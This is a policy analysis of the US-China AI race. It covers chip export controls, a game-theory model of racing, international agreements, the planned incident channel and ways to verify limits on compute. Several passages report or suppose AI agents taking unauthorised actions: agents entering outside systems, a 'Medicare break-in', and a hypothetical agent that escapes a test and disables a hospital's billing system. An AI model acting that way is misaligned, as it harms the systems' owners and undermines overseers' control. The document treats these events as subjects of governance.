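Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by BCCCI, found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March. Models from the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025. The figure predates the summer and autumn releases, and the Artificial Analysis ranking of late October suggests the gap has grown since.

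A percentage difference in test scores does not show how long a country would take to catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The lag has varied widely, because a single release can close most of the gap for a few weeks.

The lag of open-weight models also matters. Abecassis and colleagues estimate it at three to more than six months. If an American lab discovers that its new model can break into hospital networks, it can use filters to restrict access to that ability, but on that estimate a model that anyone can download might have the same ability by the following year. The lead gives hospitals some valuable months to repair their systems, but much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

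A narrow gap also complicates talks on cooperation, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, because China remains close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). He still thinks that talks could help both governments understand the risks.

### Chip controls

The US government tries to preserve its lead by limiting China's access to AI chips. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, including the H100, to China. Nvidia made slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the government restricted those too. In December 2025 Trump partly reversed this policy when he said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a stronger chip than the H100, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

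Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence. He said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, although he thought China was probably many years behind. If Chinese companies do not want the H200, offering to sell them more will not win many concessions.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule of 16 November restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is the maximum processing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips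 Abroad* (2026).

At full speed, 750 H100s would need about ten months to match the computation used to train GPT-4. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for research or a small model, but would struggle to train a frontier model with the chips the rule allows at one site. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that share work, so splitting a large training run between linked sites does not avoid the limit.

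The rule also covers chips already delivered. A data centre in Malaysia that later starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company would need American permission. Data centres that already do so have 90 days after the rule takes effect to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.

The rule may face a legal challenge because it departs from the Commerce Department's earlier view that cloud computing is a service outside export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also supported a bill to cover remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS's announcement of the rule (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with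 writing it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that American agencies disagreed.

China threatened countermeasures but kept talking to the United States. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, where manufacturers need them, but the suspension was due to expire later in November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and had reason to rely on Trump's friendship with Xi. The two presidents met in Shenzhen three days after the new rule and promised more cooperation on AI, but Zhu Feng of Nanjing University doubted that the summit would change America's choice to compete.

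Chip controls have probably limited China's computing power more than the quality of its models. The United States has about five times China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, yet Chinese labs are only months behind American ones. Their methods must be making up for much of the shortage, though the new limits on renting computing power could still slow the labs.

### A simple model of the race

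CBS News quotes Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore as saying that the two countries "face a prisoner's dilemma", in which both would be safer if both held back, but each speeds up because it fears the other. A small model can test when that description is right. Its numbers are invented to make the logic clear and are not estimates of real risks.

Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race to develop advanced AI, whose benefits are worth 100 points. If both hold back, they share the benefits and avoid disaster. If one races alone, it takes all 100 points unless a disaster occurs, which has probability *p*. Each government loses 100 points in a disaster, so the lone racer can expect 100 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*, or 100 − 200*p*. If both race, each expects half the benefits, but they take fewer precautions, so the chance of disaster rises to *q*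 = 1.5*p*.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 50; B: 50 | A: −100*p*; B: 100 − 200*p* |
| A races | A: 100 − 200*p*; B: −100*p* | Each: 50 − 150*q*, or 50 − 225*p* |

If B holds back, A gets 100 − 200*p* points by racing and 50 by holding back, so racing is better for A when *p* is below 0.25. If B races, A gets 50 − 225*p* by racing and −100*p* by holding back, so racing is better when *p* is below 0.4. B faces the same choice. The next table gives the points for a low, medium and high chance of disaster.

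| *p* | Both hold back, each | Lone racer | Government that holds back alone | Both race, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 80 | −10 | 27.5 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 40 | −30 | −17.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | −50 | −62.5 |

When *p* is below 0.25, the two governments are in Capri's prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would be better off if they held back.

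Between 0.25 and 0.4, each government does best by copying the other. Joint restraint and a race are both stable, because neither government can gain by changing course alone. Above 0.4, each does better by holding back even if the other races.

### How beliefs, leads and trust change the answer

Governments act on their own estimates of the risk, and those estimates may differ. Suppose A thinks *p* is 0.1 and B thinks it is 0.5. A will race. B will hold back because it thinks a second racer would make a bad situation worse, and it will lose. If B could convince A that *p* is above 0.25, A would no longer want to race against a government that held back. Shared tests and honest incident reports could therefore matter a great deal, even if they don't directly limit AI development.

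The severity of a disaster matters as much as its likelihood. In the model, a disaster is as bad as sole victory is good. If a disaster meant losing 1,000 points instead of 100, the two thresholds would fall from 0.25 and 0.4 to about 0.05 and 0.09. So a government that fears human extinction could prefer restraint at a level of risk that would be acceptable to a government that expects a serious but limited accident.

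The size of the lead affects which deals look fair. Suppose A is ahead and a freeze would preserve its lead, giving A 80 points and B 20. A would then gain from breaking the freeze only if *p* were below 0.1, while B would gain at any *p* below 0.4. This resembles Beijing's complaint that a slowdown would lock in American dominance. A deal that gave China a larger share of the benefits, or better access to chips, would make China less likely to break it but require the United States to give up more.

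Trust matters most between the two thresholds. At a *p* of 0.3, a government should hold back if it is more than about 56% sure that the other will. At 0.26 it needs to be about 90% sure, and at 0.38 only about 9%. Below 0.25, a government would gain by racing even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, so joint restraint also requires a penalty or a reward. At a *p* of 0.1, a government gains 30 points by breaking a deal, so a penalty worth more than that, such as losing access to new chips, would make joint restraint stable.

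### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a better-known and more detailed model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Unlike the governments in the simple model, teams can choose any level of safety from none to complete.

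The three researchers found that extra teams can increase the danger, and so can greater enmity, meaning how much a team minds if another team wins safely. Both effects are strongest when cutting corners matters more than skill. To the researchers' surprise, the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much safety it must give up to win. This is a reason not to publish detailed comparisons of capability, but it doesn't apply to sharing safety methods.

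Their model also clarifies the argument from a lead. If two teams know each other's skill, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of up to its lead divided by the level of enmity, with a maximum of 1, which means no risk. If it chose a higher level, the other team would prefer to cut corners and overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the highest level at which the leader can stay ahead is 0.5. If chip controls increased the lead to 0.3 but also increased enmity to 0.6, that level would still be 0.5, so the controls would not have improved safety.

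Amodei is right that a larger lead can allow the leader to be more cautious, provided that the effort to enlarge it does not cause too much hostility. Reducing hostility would also allow more caution, which is a reason for governments to keep talking even when the talks produce few promises.

### What the simple model leaves out

Real governments would face the choice repeatedly, perhaps with each new generation of AI models. Repetition helps cooperation because a government that cheats in one round can expect its rival to race in the next. Suppose *p* is 0.1 and each government threatens to race forever after one betrayal. The threat deters cheating if both value the next round at more than about 57% of the present one. It fails if either expects the next model to bring permanent dominance, because there would be no later round in which to punish cheating. The belief that superintelligence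 would bring such dominance therefore does more to prevent a deal than ordinary commercial competition.

The simple model also assumes that each government knows what the other has done. But a secret training run might go unnoticed for months, and a government that expects to escape detection has less reason to fear retaliation. A government that wrongly accused its rival of cheating might also start the race it wanted to avoid.

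The rivalry extends beyond the United States and China. An agreement between them would not bind Mistral in France, and several companies compete within each country. A host government can prevent its own companies from racing one another, but restraining companies abroad requires an agreement with the governments that host them, or pressure on those governments. If companies outside the two countries stay far behind, the United States and China could still achieve much of the benefit by restraining the leading companies.

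Finally, a country's interests may differ from those of the politicians who decide for it. A president might gain votes from fast growth before the next election, while most of the danger arrives after he leaves office. A president who wants a deal also needs support at home, and other politicians can make a deal harder to reach. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that Democrats were signalling they would push for stricter chip controls when the new Congress takes office in January 2027. If they succeed, Trump will have less freedom to offer chips to Xi in return for limits on AI.

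## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Governments have reached about a dozen agreements on AI since 2023, but none restrains the development of frontier models. No government has promised another that it will cap the size of training runs, delay a release or make its companies pass a safety test. Sceptics of cooperation have so far been right about limits, but less right about contact between the United States and China. Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026, most recently three days after the United States tightened its chip controls.

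The table lists the main summits and agreements and gives the depth of each one: information, notice or limits.

| Date | Event and parties | Commitment | Depth | Enforcement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley summit: 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Study the risks of frontier AI together | Information | None | More summits and an international scientific report |
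| May 2024 | Geneva talks: US and China | Discuss AI risks | Information | None | No joint statement; no second round under Biden |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit: 27 countries and the EU, without China; separately, 16 companies | Governments: work on risk thresholds. Companies: set their own | Information | None | Many companies published safety policies |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe treaty: US, Britain, the EU and others | Protect human rights and democracy when using AI | Limits on use | Binding after ratification; no penalties | Canada and Japan signed in 2025 |
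| Nov 2024 | Lima meeting: Biden and Xi | Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Limit, military | None | No agreed way to check it |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit: about 60 countries, including China | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | Information | None | The US and Britain refused to sign |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi summit: more than 80 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Voluntary projects on access, testing tools and skills | Information | None | Switzerland plans to host the next summit |
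| May 2026 | Beijing meeting: Trump and Xi | Hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments | Information | None | More detailed terms in September |
| June 2026 | G7 summit in Évian | Make digital services safer for children | Information | None | No deal on foreign access to American models |
| July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue in Geneva: 193 states | None; discussion only | Information | None | Second session in New York in May 2027 |
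| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization: 29 countries | Found a body for cooperation on AI | Information | None | China plans a headquarters in Shanghai |
| Sept 2026 | Washington meeting: Trump and Xi | Hold a regular dialogue; set up an incident channel | Information and notice | None | Scope of the channel still unclear in late November |
| Nov 2026 | Shenzhen meeting: Trump and Xi | Keep humans involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Limit, military, by word of mouth | None | No written text |

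### The summits and talks before 2026

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries that attended, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. They promised to study the danger together, and an international group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio began publishing reports on it.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to limiting frontier development. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. No government undertook to enforce the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, and no government had the power to hold it to its Seoul promise.

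At the Paris summit in February 2025, France focused more on investment and access than earlier hosts had. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and Vice President JD Vance warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They can choose how to apply the treaty to private companies and can exempt national security. The treaty does not restrict how capable a model may become.

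The Biden administration held one formal round of AI talks with China, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American export restrictions. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. The United States had already adopted the same rule for itself in 2022, so it gave up nothing by agreeing. The Lima statement shows that the two governments can accept a limit that requires little of them, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would accept a more demanding one.

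### The wide forums of 2026

India hosted the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi and made poorer countries' access to AI its main theme. The United States and China both endorsed the final declaration, partly because every project in it was voluntary. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

France invited the heads of several AI companies to the G7 summit in Évian in June. Tanner and colleagues record that executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce had a working lunch with the G7 leaders. The AI discussions covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on children's online safety. None of the declarations mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for companies to report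 on their safety practices, although officials had updated it only a month earlier. China is not a G7 member, so even a strong declaration from Évian would have covered only some of the host governments.

All 193 member states could take part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, but the meeting had no power over any of them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global system to govern AI. The United States sent a senior adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which some participants saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of developing countries to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session.

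A 40-member UN scientific panel presented its first report at the meeting. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, feared that these would politicise the evidence. Leaving them out may help governments with different policies accept the same facts, but those governments still have to decide what to do about the gap between capability and control, which the panel regards as growing.

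China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. The United States leads Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. At its June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Both groupings offer members technology and business, and neither asks them to restrain a lab. They could make joint action harder if countries come to treat AI governance as a choice between an American group and a Chinese one.

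### From Beijing to Washington

The United States and China, the two main host governments, have made more specific promises to each other than in any larger forum. The first came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. He gave no date, agenda or list of participants.

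In May, the leaders also created a Board of Trade for goods that neither side considers sensitive. This seems to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls outside the board's work, according to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations. Keeping the subjects apart protects the trade talks from the dispute over chips, but it also makes it hard for American negotiators to offer China a trade concession in return for a promise on AI.

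When Trump and Xi arrived at the September summit in Washington, Trump wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said that its development should always remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Two days later, their governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump remained reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought its new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

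Each government published its own list of results. The American wording comes from The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

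| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
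| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

These differences are small, and the promises are the same. The two texts use different names but probably have the same scope for now, because the White House uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Researchers normally use the word for a system far more capable than people, so an official who later read the American text in that sense might conclude that the channel did not cover today's models.

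The dispute over the name shows how much the two governments' accounts of the same conversation can differ. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

The Chinese account has a similar gap. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Xi had proposed this during the talks, but it does not appear in the AI item on either government's list. Because only the Chinese side reports this promise, it is weaker than one both governments have written down.

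### What the incident channel leaves open

The incident channel is the only non-weapons agreement on AI between the United States and China that would require more than an exchange of views. Some commentators have compared it with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

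Specialists who spoke to VOA gave different answers about which incidents count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

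The choice of threshold would determine how often anyone used the channel. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. If even a tenth of those organisations had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger could have led to around ten notices in a few months. Chan's might have led to none, since no one has reported that the actions caused that kind of harm. A high threshold would leave the channel unused until something terrible had happened. A low one could overwhelm officials with minor cases, but it seems better at first because officials who regularly exchange routine notices would know whom to call in an emergency.

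Deliberate attacks are harder to include. A government that had ordered a cyberattack would not announce it through the channel, and one that suspected an attack might not believe a claim that the incident was an accident. The attacked government could still use the channel to ask a direct question before retaliating.

Neither text names the agencies that would run the channel. The United States has several candidates. The Treasury negotiated the channel and, under the executive order of June 2026, leads the federal government's voluntary work with AI developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal testing body, has evaluation agreements with five large companies and probably understands the models better than the Treasury does. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy across the government. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated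 technical staff, who could work in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator.

It is also unclear what a notice would contain. A useful warning might cover which systems an agent had entered, how it got in and whether copies of it were still running. But the other government's hackers could learn a new method from a description of how it got in. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

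The United States and the Soviet Union settled some of these questions in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also agreed to use the hotline for urgent messages. The AI channel does not yet have a rule on when to use it.

Even a well-designed channel works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. In September 2026 the two armed forces agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If a military AI system caused an incident, officials would have to know in advance which channel to use.

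### Why reporting has to start at home

Triolo also argued that each government must require its own AI companies to report serious incidents before it can warn the other. Only then can the two governments agree on a threshold for passing those reports on.

If an agent from a lab in Hangzhou escaped from a test and disabled the billing system of a hospital in Ohio, the hospital would see the failure but might not know the cause. The lab might discover it in its records a week later. The Chinese government could use the channel between governments only after the lab told it what had happened, and the lab might prefer to keep quiet. Such a channel would not have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare break-in either, unless American law had required the company to tell Washington first.

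The United States has only part of the necessary system. The federal government would run the channel, but no federal law gives frontier labs a general duty to report AI incidents. California's law requires reports, within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and New York's soon will too. But these reports go to state officials. California's definition of an incident focuses on events that injure people or reveal a much greater risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that only exposed data might not qualify.

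China may be better placed to collect reports quickly, because since November 2025 it has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. That rule mainly covers failures and attacks on the operator's own network, so it may not apply when a lab's agent damages a system elsewhere. Both governments would probably need new rules, and each could write them without the other's permission.

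Domestic reporting duties would improve safety even if the channel failed, because a government that receives prompt reports can warn victims in its own country. They would also give each side some evidence about the other's good faith. If American hospitals kept finding Chinese AI agents that Beijing had never reported, Washington would have reason to doubt either China's honesty or its control over its labs. However, reporting accidents would not slow the AI development that causes them.

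### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had promised that the meeting would advance the new dialogue and help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. The Korea Times had interpreted the "next exchange" in the September text as this meeting. If that is correct, the exchange was part of an hour-long conversation that also covered trade and Iran, which left little time for technical questions.

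The best-known result comes from Bessent alone. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne reports that he also said in the interview that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that no major operation should start without a human being involved. The second rule is looser. If humans must be involved only in launching major operations, a drone could choose a target by itself once a general had ordered the attack, which the first rule would forbid.

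The word "involved" is also weak, because an officer who has one minute to approve a hundred targets proposed by a computer is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. He added that China's armed forces want AI partly to make decisions faster than their opponents, which gives them a reason to keep human checks short. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

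Trump's own remarks support a cautious reading. He said of the talks that "we didn't get into definitions". On 20 November he also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would look like, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. He may have meant the military understanding, the incident channel or something new. At the same briefing he urged American communities to accept more data centres, so he evidently did not mean a slowdown.

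According to the Chinese account, published by Xinhua and quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This covers civilian as well as military AI, but the account doesn't record any agreement by Trump. It also doesn't confirm Bessent's version, in which the presidents accepted a specific rule for their armed forces.

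The understanding may still have some value. In February 2026, both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 others supported at a conference in A Coruña, Spain. If their presidents now accept even a loose rule about human involvement, officials can build on it. A change to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would suggest that the Shenzhen understanding had an effect in the United States, but would not prove it by itself, because Trump had already ordered an update of that directive in June.

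The Shenzhen understanding covers more decisions than the Lima agreement of 2024, but the evidence for it is much weaker. A strict version could weaken both armed forces, because a weapon that needs human approval may lose to one that does not. It would not directly affect the AI companies, which could still train models of any size.

### What is left for Miami

Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also need to complete their tariff cuts there and decide the future of their trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

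In September, the United States and China agreed to establish a channel for notifying each other about AI incidents, but officials have not yet finished that work. In November, the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the two sides as having agreed "in principle to explore" a way of doing this, which is more tentative than the September texts. The newspaper may have chosen cautious words, but two months had passed without any public sign of an office, a threshold or a procedure.

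Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether the earlier agreements became working arrangements. He thinks frequent summits are valuable when they create institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. By that measure, a list of incidents and a telephone number in each capital would be a better result in Miami than another general statement about human control. Officials could agree on the list and the numbers without deciding whether either country should slow AI development.

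## Whether limits on AI development could be verified

A government that cannot tell whether its rival is cheating will not hold back its own companies for long, so even two governments that both want a limit may fail to keep one. Much of the dispute over joint action therefore depends on verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping the agreement.

The simple model of the race suggests that inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation, though they need to catch more when the penalty is small. When the chance of disaster was 0.1, a government gained 30 points by breaking a deal. If it would lose 40 points when caught, it would gain from cheating only if its chance of getting caught were below 75%. With a penalty of 100 points, a 30% chance would be enough to deter it.

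Better verification has made agreements possible before. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals late in the Cold War and eventually helped produce the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Inspectors would need to know how many AI chips a country has, which of them are in use, how large its training runs are and what they are for, and whether companies test their models before release. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reduce this to four claims, all of which must be true:

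- The work that a company reports took place as described.
- That work obeys the rules.
- The company's known chips did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large collection of chips hidden elsewhere.

A government that wanted to cheat would lie about whatever was hardest to check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to be whether it has hidden chips, because dangerous models will need fewer chips over time and small sites are hard to find.

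The table compares the main methods. Its readiness ratings draw mostly on Baker and colleagues and on Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which assesses 20 methods from an engineer's point of view.

| Method | What it reveals | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and a chip registry | Who owns how many chips | Size and location of data centres | Records now; a registry soon |
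| Satellite images and power records | Large sites, but not what they compute | Few | Now, for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| On-site inspectors | Whether the declared chips are there and intact | Layout and equipment | Now |
| Sensors on chips and cables | Whether activity matches the declared work | Patterns of use; some data traffic | Early tests |
| Features built into chips | Location, number of operations, code and data | Potentially everything, if the security fails | Location soon; the rest needs years |
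| Re-running samples of work | Whether a training run happened as declared | Weights, code and data, inside a sealed computer cluster | Needs research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Whatever staff disclose | Now, but with uncertain results |

### Counting chips

A chip registry like the one Belfield proposes would record each new chip's manufacture, every sale and its eventual scrapping, and inspectors would check samples of chips in data centres against the records. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could cover new production, because so few companies can make frontier chips. The registry would also have to include chips from China's own factories, so it would need the Chinese government's cooperation.

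Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch has matched only about 15% of the chips to particular sites, though it looked only for large sites.

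Software could help confirm where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A missing reply would be a reason to send an inspector but would not prove cheating, because the owner could have disconnected the chip.

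These records would show each government where its rival keeps its computing power, which could help it plan an attack. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite a similar danger.

### Finding data centres

Analysts can search satellite images for data centres' cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has a row of cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to identify because its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

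An image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimate of what satellites can find is based on this single analysis, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which use a lot of power at a steady rate day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, some factories and cold stores. An outside government would also need the local power company's help to get the records, whereas it can take satellite pictures without anyone's permission.

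### Could a government hide a frontier training run?

Consider a secret run of 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days. That is about 25 times the computation used for GPT-4 and five times the level at which Belfield's extra rules would begin. The calculation depends on a few assumptions:

- An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training.
- The chips achieve 40% of that speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.
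- Each chip uses about one kilowatt, including its share of the supporting equipment.

In 100 days, one chip would perform about 3.46 × 10^21 operations (10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds). Performing 5 × 10^26 operations in that time would therefore take about 145,000 chips, which would use 145 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 120,000 American homes. The table varies the assumptions. The B200 is a newer Nvidia chip, assumed to perform 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and use 1.8 kilowatts.

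| Chip | Share of full speed | Length of run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 40% | 100 days | 145,000 | 145 MW |
| H100 | 30% | 100 days | 193,000 | 193 MW |
| H100 | 50% | 100 days | 116,000 | 116 MW |
| B200 | 40% | 100 days | 64,000 | 116 MW |
| H100 | 40% | One year | 40,000 | 40 MW |

All these sites are well above the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection seems reliable, so an outside government would almost certainly find one that nobody had tried to conceal. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. The year-long run falls within that range, while the 100-day run needs more. The million or so unaccounted-for chips would be more than enough for either.

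A government that hid its chips underground or under the sea would also depend on specialist builders, any of whom might talk. Building a single secret site for a 100-day run would therefore be a very risky way to cheat. A patient government would do better to use fewer chips for longer or divide them among several sites.

### Watching what known chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. During a visit, they would compare serial numbers with the registry, check seals and cameras, and look for unexplained cables or rooms, much as nuclear inspectors already do. But a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model.

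Electrical sensors could help distinguish permitted from forbidden AI work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one advanced Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program flagged later activity that did not match. It caught nearly all the forbidden training, including training Kimpson had disguised, usually within seconds. The sensor had no access to the model's weights.

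The method depends on the operator running only permitted work during the first recording. If the operator secretly trains a model during that time, the program may treat training as normal and raise no alarm afterwards. Kimpson also used one chip and a very small model, so the result is promising but provides little evidence yet that the method would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

Inspectors could also record the data that passes into and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to do this without a processor that both sides have to trust. That would suit rival governments, since each would suspect the other of spying through its equipment. The method covers only known clusters, so it would not help inspectors find hidden ones.

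Chips could eventually contain meters that report how many operations they have performed and that could stop a chip when it reaches its permitted total. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an operator might alter the readings. Ansari cites estimates that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Replacing existing chips sooner would be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of chips from leading companies.

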